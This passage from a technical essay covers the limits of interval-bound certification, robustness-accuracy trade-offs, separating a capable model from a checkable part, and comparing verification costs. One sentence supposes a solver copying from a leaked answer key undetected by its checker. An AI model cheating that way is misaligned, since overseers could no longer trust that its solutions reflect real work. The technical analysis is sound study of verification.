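where l and u are the lowest and highest values of f on B. If B is a single point, this means that the network's output is within δ of f. So if an ordinary network is accurate and robust by a margin, another network gives almost the same outputs and IBP can prove its robustness. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to a broad class of other activation functions.

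Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a result that seems to contradict this. Their example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network should output a positive number at 0 and a negative one at the other two. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust at every radius below 1. But no ReLU network has interval bounds that prove this robustness at all of those radii.

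A small family of networks shows how both results can be true. Choose a number t, at least 0 and below 1, and let

f(x) = 1 − [ReLU(x − t) + ReLU(−x − t)] / (1 − t).

The output is 1 between −t and t, then falls in a straight line on each side and crosses zero at exactly −1 and 1. Every network in the family is therefore robust at every radius below 1. But interval bounds treat the two ReLUs as if both could be large at once, although x can't be far to the right and far to the left at the same time. For x between −ε and ε, with ε at least t, each ReLU ranges from 0 to ε − t, so the lower bound on the output is

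1 − 2(ε − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if ε is below (1 + t)/2. The points at −2 and 2 cause no trouble, because only one ReLU is active near each of them.

| t | Steepness of the slopes | IBP proves robustness for radii below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 |

For any radius below 1, some network in the family has a proof, but every network has a range of radii just below 1 for which it has none. This is consistent with both theorems. In the approximation theorem, Baader, Mirman and Vechev fix the permitted error first and then choose a network to suit it. The impossibility theorem rules out a single network that works at every radius with no error.

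Mirman and colleagues' theorem probably explains little of the poor accuracy of certified networks, although they offer it as an explanation. The gap matters only when the radius is close to half the distance between classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart. Half of that is 0.106, more than three times the large radius used in the field, 8/255 (about 0.031).

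Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit that applies at smaller radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. If the points are 2 apart, their labels alternate between −1 and 1, and the network must output exactly those labels at the points, nine points are enough to make a proof at radius 0.5 impossible, however wide the layer is. A second hidden layer removes this limit because two layers can represent a staircase function that is flat around every point, and interval bounds are exact on the flat parts.

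Tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions, but they have limits too. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) covers functions made of straight pieces. With one input, IBP can be exact for every such function that only rises or only falls, but not for a function like |x|, which does both. CROWN can also be exact for every convex function (one that only bends upwards).

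With two inputs, even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can't be exact for max(x, y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, it gives the network y + ReLU(x − y) an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network for this function has exact bounds on every box under this relaxation. This result is also consistent with the approximation theorem, since IBP bounds can get as close as anyone likes if a small error is acceptable.

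*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that relaxations that consider several ReLUs together avoid this limit. For every continuous function made of flat pieces, and every input region with flat sides, there is a network that computes the function and for which such a relaxation gives exact bounds on that region. But the construction takes an existing network and adds layers that clip its output to its exact minimum and maximum, so building the new network requires already knowing the bounds.

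The approximation theorem has a similar practical weakness. Its proof lays a grid over the input region and adds up small bumps placed on the grid. With only ten steps per pixel, the grid for an MNIST image would have 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. Baader, Mirman and Vechev do not settle how large the network must be or how hard it is to find by training. They conclude that if a developer fails to find a good certifiable network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. Mirman and colleagues add that converting an arbitrary network into a form that suits interval analysis is NP-hard.

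The theory doesn't make a large capability penalty inevitable at ordinary radii for networks of unlimited size, but nobody knows how small the penalty can get for a fixed architecture such as CNN7.

### When robustness itself costs accuracy

Part of the penalty may come from demanding robustness, whether or not anyone proves that the network is robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues this using an artificial task. Each example has a label y, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

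Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on this average.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then predicts the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature stays close to −1 or 1, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

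No classifier can have both the higher accuracy and the robustness. In 5% of examples, the strong feature is wrong and conflicts with the weak ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these, because otherwise it would make more than 1% errors. An attack creates the same kind of conflict in the other 95%, where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these examples from the first group, so it again follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is part of the task.

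Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes don't overlap like this. Besides CIFAR-10, they measured the smallest distance between classes on MNIST, which was 0.737, and on SVHN, where it was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest class. An image moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from any other, so its label stays correct. The classes in the artificial task have no such gap.

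This reply works for the images in these datasets, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure every image that could occur. Their ideal classifier also needs to know the distance to all possible images of a class, which is more than any training set provides. MNIST images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart, yet in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, people read some images as a new digit after a change of only 0.3. Images that people recognise as different digits can therefore be closer together than any two different digits in the dataset.

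*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It proves that robust classification has an irreducible error higher than the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier on unmodified inputs. For photographs, the size of this irreducible error depends on the true overlap between classes, which researchers can only estimate from a finite sample.

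Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, learning it may take more data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues this using a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A learner can find a perfectly accurate classifier for each task, but the same data may not be enough to find a robust one.

Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that learning is the problem. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, while an ordinarily trained network scored 100% and 93.8%. The robust network had enough capacity to fit its training data, but it generalised badly.

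Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced this problem. On SVHN, it raised one robust training method's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. At least part of the original penalty was therefore avoidable, although ordinary training with dropout still reached a higher clean accuracy of 96.7%.

Networks would lose any accuracy that robustness itself still requires them to give up even if developers never ran a verifier. Making robustness provable can reduce accuracy more than robustness itself does, as the CIFAR-10 comparison of PGD-trained and certified networks showed. The loss from provability was also large in De Palma's experiment on downscaled ImageNet images, where the adversarially trained teacher had 40.3% clean accuracy and the certified student had 28.2%.

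### Separating the capable part from the checkable part

If training a network to be easier to check makes it less capable, developers could divide the work between one part that does the task without any constraint and another that gives the checker what it needs. Kim and Lee's translator left the solver's accuracy intact in this way. Image classification also provides some evidence. In Bunzel's comparison for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, had the smallest gap to the best ordinary classifier, at 4.3 points.

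Separation removes the penalty only if the checkable part contains everything the checker needs. Formal mathematics meets this condition unusually well. Mao, Zhang and Vechev, for example, wrote their proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A reader doesn't need to know how the proofs were found, and only has to trust Lean and confirm that the formal statements mean what the paper claims.

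Limits on a network's output can also be easy to enforce with a separate rule. In the aircraft example from *Reluplex*, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 in certain situations. A developer could add a simple rule that lowers any score above 1,499 to 1,499 in those situations. The limit would then hold for any network, however complicated, and the rule would change nothing if the network already satisfied the limit. But this wouldn't show that the system's advice is good.

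Robustness is harder to separate. Suppose a system uses a certified network's label whenever a verifier can prove robustness at radius ε around the input image, and a more accurate network's label otherwise. An attacker could move an image to a nearby point where the proof fails, switching the system to the network without a guarantee. To prevent this, the certified network has to be robust at radius 2ε around the original image, so that its label is constant within ε of every image the attacker can reach. The system may gain accuracy on difficult images, but the developer has to train for a larger radius and run a verifier on every input.

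Separation helps least with questions about the capable part. For example, a readable solution doesn't show whether the solver copied from a leaked answer key. The checkable part can report that only if it has access to the solver's reasoning or activations. Someone then has to check that the report is true, which is the problem separation was supposed to avoid.

### Comparing costs in different units

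Certified training lowers accuracy by a margin measured in percentage points, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, monitorable reasoning can require more text per answer, and proofs take hours. These penalties are in different units, so they can't be added together, and ranking them requires judging how much each one matters, which depends on the application.

Even losses measured in percentage points aren't always comparable, and which is worse depends on the consequences of an error. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certified training lowered clean accuracy from 99.50% to 98.77%, a drop of less than a point that made errors about two and a half times as frequent. On Tiny ImageNet, a drop from 47.96% to 42.10% is almost 6 points but increases errors by only about 11%.

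To convert a compute multiple into accuracy, researchers would need to know how accuracy grows with compute on the same task. Whether a developer can afford the extra compute depends partly on the model's size. A hundredfold increase may be affordable for a small research model and impossible for the largest ones. It also depends on when the compute is used, since developers pay for training once but for longer reasoning with every answer. Proofs can likewise be needed once or repeatedly. One proof can cover every valid input of an aircraft network, while each new photograph needs its own. A shorter time limit reduces the time spent on proofs but may leave some robust images uncertified, so proof time and certified accuracy aren't independent.

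The benefits also differ in kind, since one method gives a proof of robustness and another gives a solution that people can check more quickly. The method with the smaller penalty therefore isn't necessarily the better choice. Bunzel doesn't combine even clean and robust accuracy into one score, because any single number would hide part of the trade-off.

A fair comparison of two training methods should fix the task, the training data, the property, the checked region and the checker. Training data is easy to overlook, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in Bunzel's comparison used extra data. Fixing the checker includes setting the same time limit for a verifier, minutes per solution for a human reader or false alarm rate for a monitor. Both methods should also get the same total compute, including compute for training teachers and searching for good settings. The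 ordinary network needs as much tuning as the checkable one, on data outside the final test.

Whether to fix the architecture depends on the question. Researchers who want to know how much a training method itself reduces capability should use the same architecture with and without it. Developers who want to know how much capability they would give up by adopting the method should choose the best architecture they can find for each case within the budget. Both comparisons require several training runs at different settings to compare whole Pareto fronts and to tell a real difference from a lucky seed.
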